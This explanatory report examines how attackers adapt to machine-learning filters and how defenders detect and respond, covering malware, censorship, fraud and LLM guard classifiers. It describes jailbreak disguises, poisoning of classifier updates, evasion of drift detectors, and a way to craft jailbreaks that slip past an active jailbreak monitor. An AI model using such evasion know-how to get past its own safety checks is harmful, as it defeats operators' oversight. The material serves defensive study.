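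The detector converts each program into an image. One attacker knew the whole model and changed the image directly, without having to produce a working program. This attack succeeded every time against the undefended detector. A second attacker, who changed real programs and saw only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time. The same attack had succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the newer detector's image processing, which makes small local changes less visible. The low success rate is therefore not evidence that monthly updating protects against attack.

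Training detectors against each attack cut its success rate to as little as 3.2% for altered images and to about 5% for altered programs. But detectors trained on altered programs still failed every time against altered images, and training on altered images gave no consistent protection against altered programs. Detectors trained on small changes to images also did badly against larger ones.

Li and colleagues also measured how long the updates took. An ordinary monthly update took about 14 minutes of computing. Adding attacks on the new month's programs raised this to 46 minutes and hardly affected the detection of ordinary malware. Attacking the older programs as well took 18.4 hours. This lowered attack success only from about 5% to 3%, and it reduced the detection of ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points. A defender with little time would do better with the 46-minute update.

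The samples were small in some months. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that every detector caught, which left between 54 and 541 files per test.

### Four rounds between a censor and an evader

In *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026), both sides retrain repeatedly. The defender is a censor who blocks certain applications, and the opponent is an evader trying to use them. The traffic is encrypted, so the censor's classifier relies on the size, direction and timing of a connection's first 30 packets. The evader enlarges or delays packets to make the connection resemble a particular permitted application, such as video streaming. The experiment limits the added data to 30% and the added time to 50%.

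In each round, the evader trained a new disguise program from scratch against a stand-in for the censor's classifier. The censor then retrained on its original data plus an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic, all correctly labeled. The table shows the evader's success after the evader had retrained in response.

| Times the censor had retrained | Connections taken for the chosen application |
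|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% |

Each fall in the evader's success rate is slightly more than half the size of the one before. If that continued, the rate would level off just below 40%, although four rounds are too few to be sure. The success rate of the best other evasion method fell to 17.8%, so the outcome depends heavily on how inventive the attacker is.

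The percentages in the table measure how often the censor mistook a disguised connection for one chosen application, which is harder to achieve than getting past the censor. If the censor mistakes a blocked call for some other permitted application, the call gets through but counts as a failure. After the first retraining, the censor mistook 62.8% of disguised connections for the chosen application and failed to recognise the true application in 72.5%. The share that would have escaped blocking lies between these figures, because the censor may have mistaken some connections for another blocked application.

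The evader also had the unrealistic advantage of seeing all 30 packets before it changed the first one. When it had to disguise each packet as it arrived, its average success rate against a censor that had not retrained was 33.2% on the same data and 5.6% on mobile-phone traffic. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the results with advance knowledge as an upper bound. They did not repeat the four rounds without that knowledge.

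The censor gained more from having its classifier observe more packets than from the four rounds of retraining. When the classifier waited for 100 packets instead of 30, the evader's success rate fell from 82.4% to 26.1%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. But the evader still disguised only the first 30 packets, and a fair comparison with retraining would let the evader adapt to the longer window. Waiting also lets more of a blocked connection through before the censor acts.

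Each time the censor retrained, it discarded the disguised traffic from earlier rounds. An evader might have done better by returning to an old disguise, as the simulated spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, but the experiment did not test this.

### An intruder and a defender that both learn

Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, simulated a longer contest over a network intrusion detector. They divided recorded network traffic into 120 batches that the two sides used in turn. The attacker changed technical settings in malicious packets until the current detector accepted them. The defender then received the altered packets along with new traffic and chose among four ways to update the detector.

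The table averages results across three versions of the attacker, each with a different learning method. The home-device figures give each class equal weight, because that dataset contains unequal numbers of harmless and malicious packets.

| Traffic | Defender | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-type network, 2017 | Before updating | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| Office-type network, 2017 | After updating | 93.9% | 77.3% |
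| Home devices, 2023 | Before updating | 95.2% | 69.2% |
| Home devices, 2023 | After updating | 83.9% | 67.5% |

On the 2017 traffic, the defender recovered about a third of the accuracy it had lost to the attacker. On the home-device traffic, the updates lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and did not help against the attack. The paper's headline gain of 30% seems to come from a separate test, in which adapting the detector to a new dataset raised its accuracy from 62–65% to as much as 92%. If so, the 30% does not measure the gain against an attacker who responds.

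Training the detector on its own confident predictions was the least useful way to update it. Over time the defender did this less often and more often requested correct labels for a few packets. This agrees with Piet and colleagues' finding that self-labelling can fail when new attacks differ too much from old ones. The defender faced no label delay, since it learned immediately how much each update had changed its accuracy.

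### Poisoning the update

If a drift detector triggers model updates, an attacker can cause needless updates by sending unusual but harmless inputs, or hide a real change by sending familiar inputs.

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages a day and its owner retrains it when more than 5% look unfamiliar. On a normal day, 300 look unfamiliar, so an attacker can trigger retraining by sending 211 more. If a new scam raises the number of unfamiliar messages to 600, the scammers can keep the share at 5% by adding 2,000 familiar ones. In this example, triggering a false alarm takes far fewer messages than hiding real drift, but an attacker with a large botnet could do either.

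Drift staged by an attacker is difficult to tell from real drift because both consist of data the model has not seen. A defender can limit the influence of extreme examples and wait to respond until a change persists across several batches. This works better against scattered false examples than against a large, consistent set that resembles a new kind of normal traffic. Waiting also delays the response to a real attack. Some attackers may not need to send extra traffic. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in patterns that commonly used drift detectors miss.

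In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. From a month's total of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps, the drift detector selected the 500 most unusual for people to inspect. Malware had to look harmless to the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the defender's original training data and used it to build stand-in models.

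Against the classifier alone, larger disguises generally worked better, and the largest got nearly all the Windows malware through. When one type of drift detector was added, success fell once the disguise became too large, because heavily altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Attacks designed against the classifier did better against the other type of drift detector, which treated files far from the boundary between harmful and harmless as normal. A heavily altered file could end up far on the harmless side. How much a drift detector can restrict an attacker therefore depends on how it defines "unusual".

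Yang and colleagues then let the attacker poison the next update. The attacker planted harmless files containing a hidden pattern, so that the retrained models would associate the pattern with harmless software and accept malware that contained it. The planted files were correctly labeled as harmless, so checking the labels before an update would not have exposed them.

Planting more files sometimes made the attack less successful. The drift detector had to learn to tell the planted files apart, which pushed files with the pattern away from ordinary harmless ones and made them look unusual again. But the experiment covered only one update and assumed that every file added to the training data came from the attacker. A real attacker would usually supply a smaller share but could adjust the next batch after seeing how the first one worked.

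### Who has the last move

A defence looks stronger if the test ends before the attacker can respond. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the 12 published language-model defences it tested failed once attackers adapted to them. In the 2026 contests over malware and network traffic, defenders could recover much of the lost protection by training on the new attacks, but this protection could disappear when the attacker gained a new method. It is uncertain how far these contest results apply to language models, because people can reword a request in many more ways than a simulated attacker can alter a packet.

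Replaying the attacks that prompted an update to a guard classifier shows only whether it now catches those attacks. A developer should therefore let the attackers adapt to the updated version before measuring its miss rate.

### How realistic the simulated attackers are

Some simulated attackers are stronger than most real ones because they have full access to the model, exact confidence scores or knowledge of packets that have not yet arrived. Testing against full access still makes sense for a defender who does not know what might leak. Simulating repeated attempts is more realistic, since Saul and colleagues describe attackers practising on public scanners, although a private detector may give them fewer chances.

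In other ways, the simulated attackers are weaker than real ones. They choose from a fixed set of changes, while a criminal group can rewrite its malware, switch to another kind of attack or buy a new method. The jump from 8.7% to 91.3% in McFadden and colleagues' test shows how much better a defence can look when attackers are limited to a fixed set of changes. Simulated attackers also rarely save an evasion for later, and they do not give up when an attack stops being profitable.

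Few of these studies limit the attacker's time. Giving each side one turn per round makes them equally fast, although the theory of turn order suggests that relative speed can change the outcome. Four rounds could represent four days or four years, so the results don't show how long adaptation takes.

The number of attempts translates roughly into time. McFadden and colleagues' attacker averaged 7.4 attempts per app over all pairings. That takes about seven seconds at one attempt per second, or about a week if each attempt requires a new account that takes a day to obtain. If the defender needs seven days to respond, exposure would be almost 100% in the first case and about 49% in the second. These estimates leave out the time needed to train the attacker and treat the average as though every app eventually got through. Even so, the attacker's speed depends on how easily it can test its work,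 which the defender partly controls.

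## What operators of deployed filters have observed

Operators of deployed filters face opponents who adapt at their own pace, unlike the simulated attackers in staged contests. Some operators have published how long attacks ran before anyone noticed them and how long fixes took, but much less about how soon opponents got past the fixes.

### Fast and slow signals at Facebook

Speed mattered at Facebook because attacks could spread from user to user. In the phishing attack that Stein and colleagues show in a graph, the phishers began with a few accounts and used each one they stole to reach its owner's friends. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Chain letters, which ordinary users pass on in good faith, sometimes grew to 1% to 5% of all communication on the site within minutes.

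At first, adding a feature to a classifier was slow because engineers had to write it into the code, review and test it, and install it on thousands of machines. They then built a small programming language that let them combine existing measurements into new features and load these while the system was running.

Facebook used some features that were quick to compute and others that took much longer. A count of how often people had posted a link in the past hour was up to date within 15 milliseconds. The number of different people who had posted the link could be a day old, because the system had to combine all of the previous day's posts. Quick features shorten the response time, while features that combine a lot of data lengthen the adaptation time because they are harder to work around.

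Some attackers got past a check without fooling a classifier. When Facebook gave an infected computer a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, malware called Koobface showed the puzzle to the computer's owner and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it. Many people did, and Koobface passed about as often as a human would. The best defense against such malware was users marking its messages as spam.

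### Phishing sites that last 21 hours

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed phishing attacks using the records of a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many fake login pages load images from the real company's servers or send victims to its website afterwards, so the company's logs record visits to the fake pages. The logs from October 2018 to September 2019 held 4.8 million such visits that the company could trace to known customers.

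The table gives the average timeline. Detection means the site appeared on a list of known phishing sites. The percentages show how often attacks succeeded in browsers with built-in phishing warnings, relative to just before detection.

| Hours from detection | Event |
|---|---|
| −9.7 | First visit, probably by the attacker testing the site |
| −8.7 | First victim |
| +1 | Success falls to 72% |
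| +2 | Success falls to 44% |
| +7 | Success falls below 10% |
| +12.4 | Last victim |

The average site was undetected for 41% of the time between its first and last victim, but about 63% of the victims came in those hours. Measuring exposure in hours therefore understates the harm. Victims arrived more slowly after detection, and some were apparently still following links in old e-mails a day or more later, when spam filters had started blocking new messages.

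A few campaigns were also much more successful than average. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims. One campaign ran for 259 days and drew 145,000 visits from known customers, even though people had reported 41 of its web addresses. Detecting one address did little to end a campaign like that.

The company could still protect many customers who had given away their passwords by matching phishing-site visits to accounts and securing those accounts before any fraud occurred. At least 7.4% of the known customers who visited a phishing site later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. The earliest fraud came less than an hour after the visit, so the company had to act quickly in some cases.

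### More card fraud in smaller amounts

Payment fraud in Britain shows how opponents can adapt over years. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, the most since 2021, in a record 4.06 million cases. The industry stopped 70% by value of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. Most unauthorised fraud involves cards. The shares and averages in the table are calculated from the report's card totals.

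| Card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value stopped | £986m | £1,333m |
| Value lost | £618m | £595m |
| Share stopped | 61% | 69% |
| Cases with a loss | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
| Average loss per case | £340 | £158 |

The banks' defenses improved as measured by the value of fraud, but the number of cases doubled because criminals now take smaller amounts from many more cards. Operators who tracked only value would miss this change, and they would conclude that the defenses had failed if they tracked only the number of cases.

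Banks also began asking customers to confirm online purchases with a one-time passcode. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes, much as Koobface had got people to solve its puzzles. UK Finance believes the codes have still helped reduce the average loss.

Criminals have also changed how they trick people into sending them money. In 2020, more than half of the losses from such scams came from redirected payments, in which a customer means to pay a solicitor or a bank, for example, but pays a criminal instead. By 2025 the share was less than a quarter. Banks can catch some redirected payments by checking that the name on the account is the one the customer expects. This check does not catch scams in which the customer pays the intended person for something fake, such as an investment, because the name is correct. Losses from those scams rose by 35% in a year to £437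 million.

These figures do not measure adaptation time. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance counts a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud. Some of the scams behind the 2025 losses therefore began much earlier, although UK Finance says this alone cannot explain the increase. UK Finance represents the banks, which have to reimburse many victims, and it is campaigning for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost.

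### A burst of fraud that retraining missed

Late labels can make retraining useless against a short attack. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where Tan was an intern and Ma works. The sample contained 813 frauds. Most weeks had between 38 and 103, but the eighth had 235. Of those, 206 belonged to one coordinated attack that used small payments.

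Coinbase often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer disputes it. The replay therefore withheld correct labels from the new system for about two weeks. An attack that lasts a week or less ends before its first labels arrive, so even weekly retraining cannot teach a model to recognise it in time.

The study compared three defenses with a conventional model that was never retrained. The first was the same model with periodic retraining. The second was a language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent ones, without retraining. The third, the full system, added rules to that language model each week. A separate language model proposed the rules after studying missed frauds, and an ordinary program accepted only those that past outcomes supported. The table shows the change in the share of fraud caught, in percentage points.

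| Defense | All nine weeks | The 206-fraud attack | 55 high-value frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, retrained | +4.1 | +9.2 | −3.7 |
| Language model with recent history | +5.0 | +38.4 | −16.4 |
| Language model with weekly rules | +12.3 | +41.7 | +10.9 |

The language model caught much more of the attack because a sudden run of payments looks odd next to a customer's history, even if nobody has labelled an example. But without the weekly rules, it did worse on high-value fraud. The last column covers few cases, so 10.9 points is only six frauds. The language model also had a slight advantage because it blocked about 6% of payments, while the conventional models blocked 5%. Tan and colleagues report that it still did better on the attack when every system blocked 6%.

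Checking the rules before using them proved important. Another version, in which a language model wrote itself notes about past mistakes and applied them unchecked, blocked 15% to 41% of payments, depending on the model.

These results came from a replay, so the fraudsters could not respond to the new defenses. The language models also took more than a second per payment, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the conventional models, so the design uses them only for payments that a faster system flags as suspicious or unclear.

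### Investigators and changing tactics

In many fraud systems, people have to investigate suspicious cases before anyone can update a model. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a system deployed in online retail, lets the limit on the number of investigations change from month to month. If fraudsters change tactics when few investigators are available, the response will be slower even if retraining is fast.

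The Chinese retailer JD.com uses a language model to help its investigators. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SHERLOCK* that the model had to learn the company's business before it was useful. Without that knowledge, it treated 20 orders to one restaurant from the same internet address as proof of automated fraud, although such orders are normal on a university campus. Staff can correct mistakes like this immediately by adding to a knowledge base that the model consults, and JD.com periodically retrains the model on their corrections.

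In live tests, experts accepted 82% of the system's conclusions, and the number of cases investigated each day rose almost fivefold. Over 90 days, changes in fraudsters' tactics lowered the acceptance rate twice, and it recovered both times. That is about one change every six weeks, but two changes are too few to establish a rate. The acceptance rate measures how often experts agreed with the system on the cases it examined, so it provides little information about fraud that never reached an investigator.

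Operators often report how well a new model worked when they introduced it. The payments company Stripe raised its detection of card testing, in which criminals try stolen cards to see which still work, from 59% to 97% when it first deployed a new model, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. The 97% was measured before criminals had a chance to respond. Twitter's filter for fake accounts also did well at first but lost much of its effect within two weeks.

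### Sangfor's self-updating guard classifier

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an update cycle for a guard classifier. It describes how Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, automated most of the work of updating the classifier that screens requests to its customers' language models and the models' replies. Two of the authors work for Sangfor, and Ming was an intern there.

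Sangfor's staff used to find each new attack, analyse it, label examples by hand, retrain the classifier and redeploy it. This took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, including 40 to 90 hours of labelling and retraining, and the team could handle three or four threats a month.

The automated cycle, in use since April 2026, starts when the classifier misses either a familiar harmful request in a new disguise or a request on a topic it was never trained to treat as harmful. Staff find new disguises through customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. Customers also report new topics. For example, a bank noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling.

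Sangfor also searches its traffic for new topics automatically. A program measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the ten most similar ones in the training data. It keeps the conversations that are further away than 99% of the training data are from one another, and groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

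After staff confirm a failure, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones. For gambling, the harmless examples include text that discourages betting, so that the classifier does not learn to block the whole topic.

Another program checks the format and label of each example and sends faulty ones back. It then runs the current classifier eight times on each remaining example. It keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the batch. Sangfor adds these to the examples from earlier rounds and retrains from the original base model, so a bad update doesn't carry over into the next one.

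The new version is ready to deploy if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on every earlier threat. If it scores below 0.90 on the new threat, the language models write new examples. If the result is in between, the classifier gets an extra round of training on the examples it still gets wrong. Staff take over after two failures.

| Step | Approximate time |
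|---|---|
| Staff confirm the failure and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write new examples | 5 hours |
| Programs check and select them | 3 hours |
| Retraining | 6 hours |
| Extra training, if needed | 8 hours |

A full cycle therefore takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. Ming and colleagues say this is about a fifth of the time needed before. Their ranges suggest a smaller reduction in most cases, since even 16 hours is 40% of the shortest manual time and 18% of the longest.

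Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the automated cycle handled 14. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the language models that write the examples were also weak in that language.

The number of threats matters as much as the time each one takes. The old process could handle three or four threats a month, so it would have handled only six to eight of the 15 that arrived in two months. If threats kept arriving at that rate, the backlog would keep growing and each new threat would wait longer for a response.

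### Fewer misses and fewer false alarms

Ming and colleagues tested the classifier in detail on six of the threats, three disguises and three topics. They report miss rates and false alarm rates for one of each:

| Threat | Classifier | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | Original | 57.4% | 17.8% |
| Requests for help with gambling | Updated | 1.1% | 1.5% |
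| Requests in a new disguise | Original | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| Requests in a new disguise | Updated | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The original classifier caught almost all of the disguised requests, but only because it blocked most requests written in that style, including two-thirds of the harmless ones. An operator who measured only misses would not have noticed this problem. The update improved the classifier by letting legitimate users through.

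Later updates did not undo earlier ones. After six rounds, the classifier still scored at least 0.96 on all six threats. Its scores on six general safety tests changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points out of 100. It also did well on published attacks that used the same three kinds of disguise, which suggests it had learned more than the particular examples in Sangfor's traffic.

Comparisons with other companies' classifiers are less informative. None of those classifiers scored above 0.27 on false claims about territorial sovereignty. Their developers may never have meant to block such claims, so a low score could reflect a different policy as much as a weakness. For the same reason, a faster update cycle improves alignment only if the people who confirm the failures choose the right things to block.

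Ming and colleagues also did not measure how long people took to find a way past each new version. They tested each version on the kind of threat that prompted the update.

### Time lost before anyone notices

Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours start when the company finds a failure, so they exclude the time an attack works unnoticed. If opponents need 10 days to find each new evasion, a one-day response means they have a working evasion 9% of the time. If each evasion first goes unnoticed for a week, that rises to 44%. With the old process, which took two weeks of work after a failure was found, it would have been 68%.

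A guard classifier can detect some attacks by itself. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. Their tests of LlamaGuard, a widely used guard classifier from Meta, showed why this might help. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of the same kinds of request in three disguises. The new classifier flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar in their tests.

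It did less well on the threats that Sangfor had found in service. Ming and colleagues, who tested it as a competitor to their own system, report that it never reacted to two of the three harmful topics, because the requests were worded like ordinary ones. It reacted to the other four threats, but marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unfamiliar. An automatic trigger of this kind can be useless against harmful requests that look normal, even if it reacts quickly to disguises that look strange.

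Sangfor could have removed the two hours of human work by letting its trigger start an update directly. It kept the human check because that check makes the system harder to poison.

### Operators mostly see the attacks they catch

Every measurement from a deployed system has a selection problem, because the operator knows only about the attacks that were blocked or later reported. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attacks in a month and stops 600, and users report 100 of the 400 that get through. The operator calculates a miss rate of 14% (100 of 700 known attacks), when the true rate is 40%. If the attackers then choose victims who are less likely to notice, reports may fall to 50 and the calculated miss rate to 8%, although the filter has not improved.

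Most of the figures above cover only attacks that someone eventually detected. Sangfor handled 14 of the 15 threats it knew about. Oest and colleagues could time only phishing sites that eventually appeared on a list, and they saw only 39% of the host names on those lists. Sites that nobody ever listed may have lasted much longer than 21 hours.

Operators can look for attacks outside their own traffic, as Sangfor does by reading research papers and forums. Stripe's founders wrote in their 2025 annual letter that employees read the chat groups where fraudsters gather (eFinancialCareers, *Why employees of fintech Stripe "lurk in the internet's sketchier chat groups"*). Reading these groups can reveal a method before it appears in the company's data, but only if criminals discuss it where outsiders can read it.

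Once a filter has stopped a payment, the operator may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so false alarms are hard to count. Tan and colleagues estimated them from payments that their system had rated slightly less risky than the blocked ones and allowed. Facebook measured them more directly by exempting a small group of users from each countermeasure and observing what happened, for example whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. For a bank, the same test would mean letting some suspected fraud go through.

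Leaving out a group in this way shows what happens to inputs that the filter flags, but does not reveal attacks that it mistakes for harmless inputs. A second, independent check can find some of those. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that screens both the prompts a language model receives and its replies. When the second check catches a harmful reply, the system adds the prompt that produced it to the list of attacks used by the first. The list started empty, and the system's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after an average of 90 hostile prompts. The system does not add attacks that get past both checks, however often people use them.

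## Detecting that an opponent has adapted

Even a fast update can't start until the operator finds out that attacks are getting through. Most of the examples below use one imaginary service that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them hostile. Its guard classifier normally misses 5% of the hostile requests. An opponent then finds an evasion that raises the miss rate to 50%, so 50 attacks a day get through instead of five.

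### Error rates on labelled attacks

The most direct signal that an opponent has adapted is the model's error rate. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that methods that track a model's performance are considered more reliable than those that track only its inputs, because they focus on cases where the model is doing badly.

Suppose staff establish the correct labels of 20 hostile requests a day, of which the classifier normally misses one on average. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one day's misses reach a set number. A method from factory quality control called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", also takes earlier days into account. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes each day:

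S = max(0, previous S + misses − k).

Each day, the operator adds the number of misses minus k to a running total S, which cannot fall below zero. The value of k lies between the normal number of daily misses and the number the operator wants to detect. With k = 2, ordinary days lower S toward zero and a run of bad days raises it. An alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, here 4. If six days bring 1, 3, 0, 4, 3 and 3 misses, S takes the values 0, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4, so the alarm sounds on the sixth day, although no single day had more than four misses.

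The table compares the rules by their average times in days, assuming that misses are independent.

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 10% miss rate | Time to detect a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in a day | 13 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 misses in a day | 63 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 misses in a day | 389 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 6 misses in a day | 3,037 | 89 | 5.1 |
| CUSUM total of 4 | 785 | 15 | 2.5 |

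A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. CUSUM does better than the five-miss rule in every column, most clearly for the smaller change. The right threshold depends on how much effort it takes to investigate a false alarm and on how many monitors the operator runs. Fifty independent monitors that each give a false alarm every 389 days would together produce one about every eight days, and staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

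Detection delay is part of the response time r, so it also raises exposure. If an opponent needs 10 days to adapt, a fix takes one day, and the evasion raises the miss rate to 20%, then the evasion works for less than a fifth of the time under the three-miss rule and almost two-fifths under the six-miss rule. Late labels can matter more than the choice of rule. With a two-week label delay, as in the Coinbase replay, even the three-miss rule would raise its alarm more than 15 days after the evasion began.

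If an opponent uses a new evasion in only one attack in twenty and it always succeeds, the miss rate doubles from about 5% to about 10%, and CUSUM takes about 15 days to detect the change. Finding the 20 labelled attacks is even harder. If they all come from attacks that the classifier blocked or that victims reported, the sample omits attacks that nobody noticed.

### Changes in unlabelled traffic

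Without labels, an operator can still look for changes in the inputs. One of the drift detectors that Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried was maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that compares two batches of files. It measures how similar the files are within each batch and between the two batches. If both batches come from the same source, these similarities should be about equal. The test then shuffles the files between the batches many times and recalculates the gap each time, to find how large a gap chance alone would produce. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the data have probably changed.

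This takes only as long as filling a batch, but it shows that the inputs have changed, not that the classifier is wrong about them. The change may also be too small to notice. In the imaginary service, the new evasion changes 50 requests in a million, while a news story or the start of a school term could change thousands. Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not face this problem because their batches contained only malware.

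An operator is more likely to notice that an opponent has adapted by looking at narrower patterns. An extra 50 requests a day containing a particular turn of phrase would stand out if it normally appears in 20, but would go unnoticed if it normally appears in 10,000, because chance alone makes that count vary by about 100.

Sudden drift is the easiest kind to detect, so an opponent can change its requests gradually to avoid notice. It can also hide a change among familiar inputs, as the staged contests showed.

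### Random and risk-weighted audits

In a random audit, people read a sample of all requests, including those that the classifier accepted. Opponents cannot avoid the sample because they do not know which requests will be in it. However, audits are slow to detect a change because attacks are rare. Auditors who read 1,000 requests a day from the imaginary service find one hostile request every ten days on average. If the miss rate jumps to 50%, the classifier misses only half of the hostile requests in the sample, so the auditors take about 20 days on average to find the first missed attack, and about 1,000 attacks get through in that time.

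Even that first find is weak evidence that the opponent has adapted, because at the normal miss rate of 5%, the audit would still have about a 10% chance of finding a missed attack within 20 days. If auditors also mislabel one in 1,000 harmless requests as hostile, they will report one false find a day, or about 20 for each real one. They would have to read 20,000 requests a day to find one missed attack a day on average.

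Risk-weighted sampling directs most of this effort to requests that are more likely to be hostile. Suppose a cheap program picks out the riskiest 10,000 requests each day, and these include 40 of the 50 missed attacks. The operator audits 900 of them and takes the other 100 audits from the rest of the traffic. The audit now finds an average of 3.6 missed attacks a day, and the first one after about seven hours. That speed depends on how well the program's idea of risk fits the new evasion:

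| Missed attacks among the riskiest 10,000 | First find, random audit | First find, risk-weighted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 20 days | 7 hours |
| 0.5 of 50, as in ordinary traffic | 20 days | 20 days |
| None | 20 days | 198 days |

The weighted audit is therefore much less likely than the random one to catch an opponent whose requests both the program and the classifier rate as harmless. This is a reason to keep a substantial random sample and to base the risk score on information the classifier doesn't use.

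To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the operator also has to correct for the unequal sampling. Each attack the audit finds among the 10,000 riskiest requests represents about 11 missed attacks, because the audit covers 900 of those requests. Each attack it finds in the rest of the traffic represents 9,900. Because a single attack found there can raise the estimate so much, the operator should investigate further before relying on the estimate.

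AI companies already choose data for review in a similar way. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth examining when the company evaluates a model's safety.

### The operator's own test attacks

Test attacks help when real attacks are rare, since an operator can send thousands of them overnight and already knows that each one is hostile. A fixed set of test attacks is good for checking whether an update has damaged the classifier. But it is almost useless for detecting that opponents have adapted, because an unchanged classifier generally gives the same answers to the same inputs, however much real opponents have changed. To detect adaptation, testers have to keep searching for new attacks.

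The time testers need to find a weakness in the model gives the operator a rough estimate of how long real opponents will take to adapt, before any of them has done so. The estimate will be too long if outsiders are more skilled or more numerous than the testers. Some companies get help from outsiders through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal in October with an automated system. The company compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and matching the bounty participants does not mean matching a state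 with a large team. Still, an operator can rerun an automated attacker after every update without waiting for outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

The operator also needs to know how often test attacks succeed in normal conditions. According to the review *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, Google DeepMind found that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. An alarm triggered by every success would sound almost constantly, so the operator has to look for a rise in the success rate, for example with CUSUM.

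### Harm reported from outside

Reports from victims, customers and researchers can reveal attacks that passed every internal check. Unlike a miss rate, they also show which failures did real damage. But they can arrive weeks after the attack, or even years later for investment scams.

Misuse of language models is harder to report than payment fraud. Someone who receives a scam e-mail written with a chatbot usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's, so a report is unlikely to reach the right operator. An opponent can also choose victims who are unlikely to complain or, as attackers did at Facebook, try to manipulate the reports.

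### Testing what a suspicious prompt unlocks

Opponents can reword a jailbreak endlessly, but it still has to make the model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. Piet and colleagues based their active monitor on this. It works in three steps:

1. A separate program checks the language model's reply to each prompt. If the reply is not harmful, the monitor ignores the prompt.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
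3. The monitor combines the surrounding text with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the text a jailbreak.

The monitor counts different kinds of harm because some long prompts make the model answer the original request again instead of the new one. All ten replies may then be harmful in the same way, so the prompt scores only one.

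At a false alarm rate of 1%, the active monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, since it was not designed to detect the ones that failed. The detector that retrained weekly on its own labels missed only 0.2% at the same false alarm rate. But the active monitor needed no training and worked equally well throughout the ten months of data. It also did far better than the trained detector against the two unfamiliar automated attack methods.

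When Piet and colleagues ran the active monitor on everything the trained detector had accepted, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. In the imaginary service, that would mean about 1,000 more false alarms a day to catch one more attack every ten days. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a new method arrives, but not while jailbreaks change gradually. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to bring possible new threats to human analysts, who could add examples to the detector's training data. Analysts could not read thousands of false alarms a day, but they might be able to review them if a program grouped prompts that share the same text.

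An opponent who knew about the active monitor could write a jailbreak that worked for only one request, which the third step would reject. The opponent would then need a separate jailbreak for every harmful request, so the monitor would still make attacks take more work. A jailbreak might also work on the operator's main model but not on the small model that runs the test.

### What a quiet monitor means

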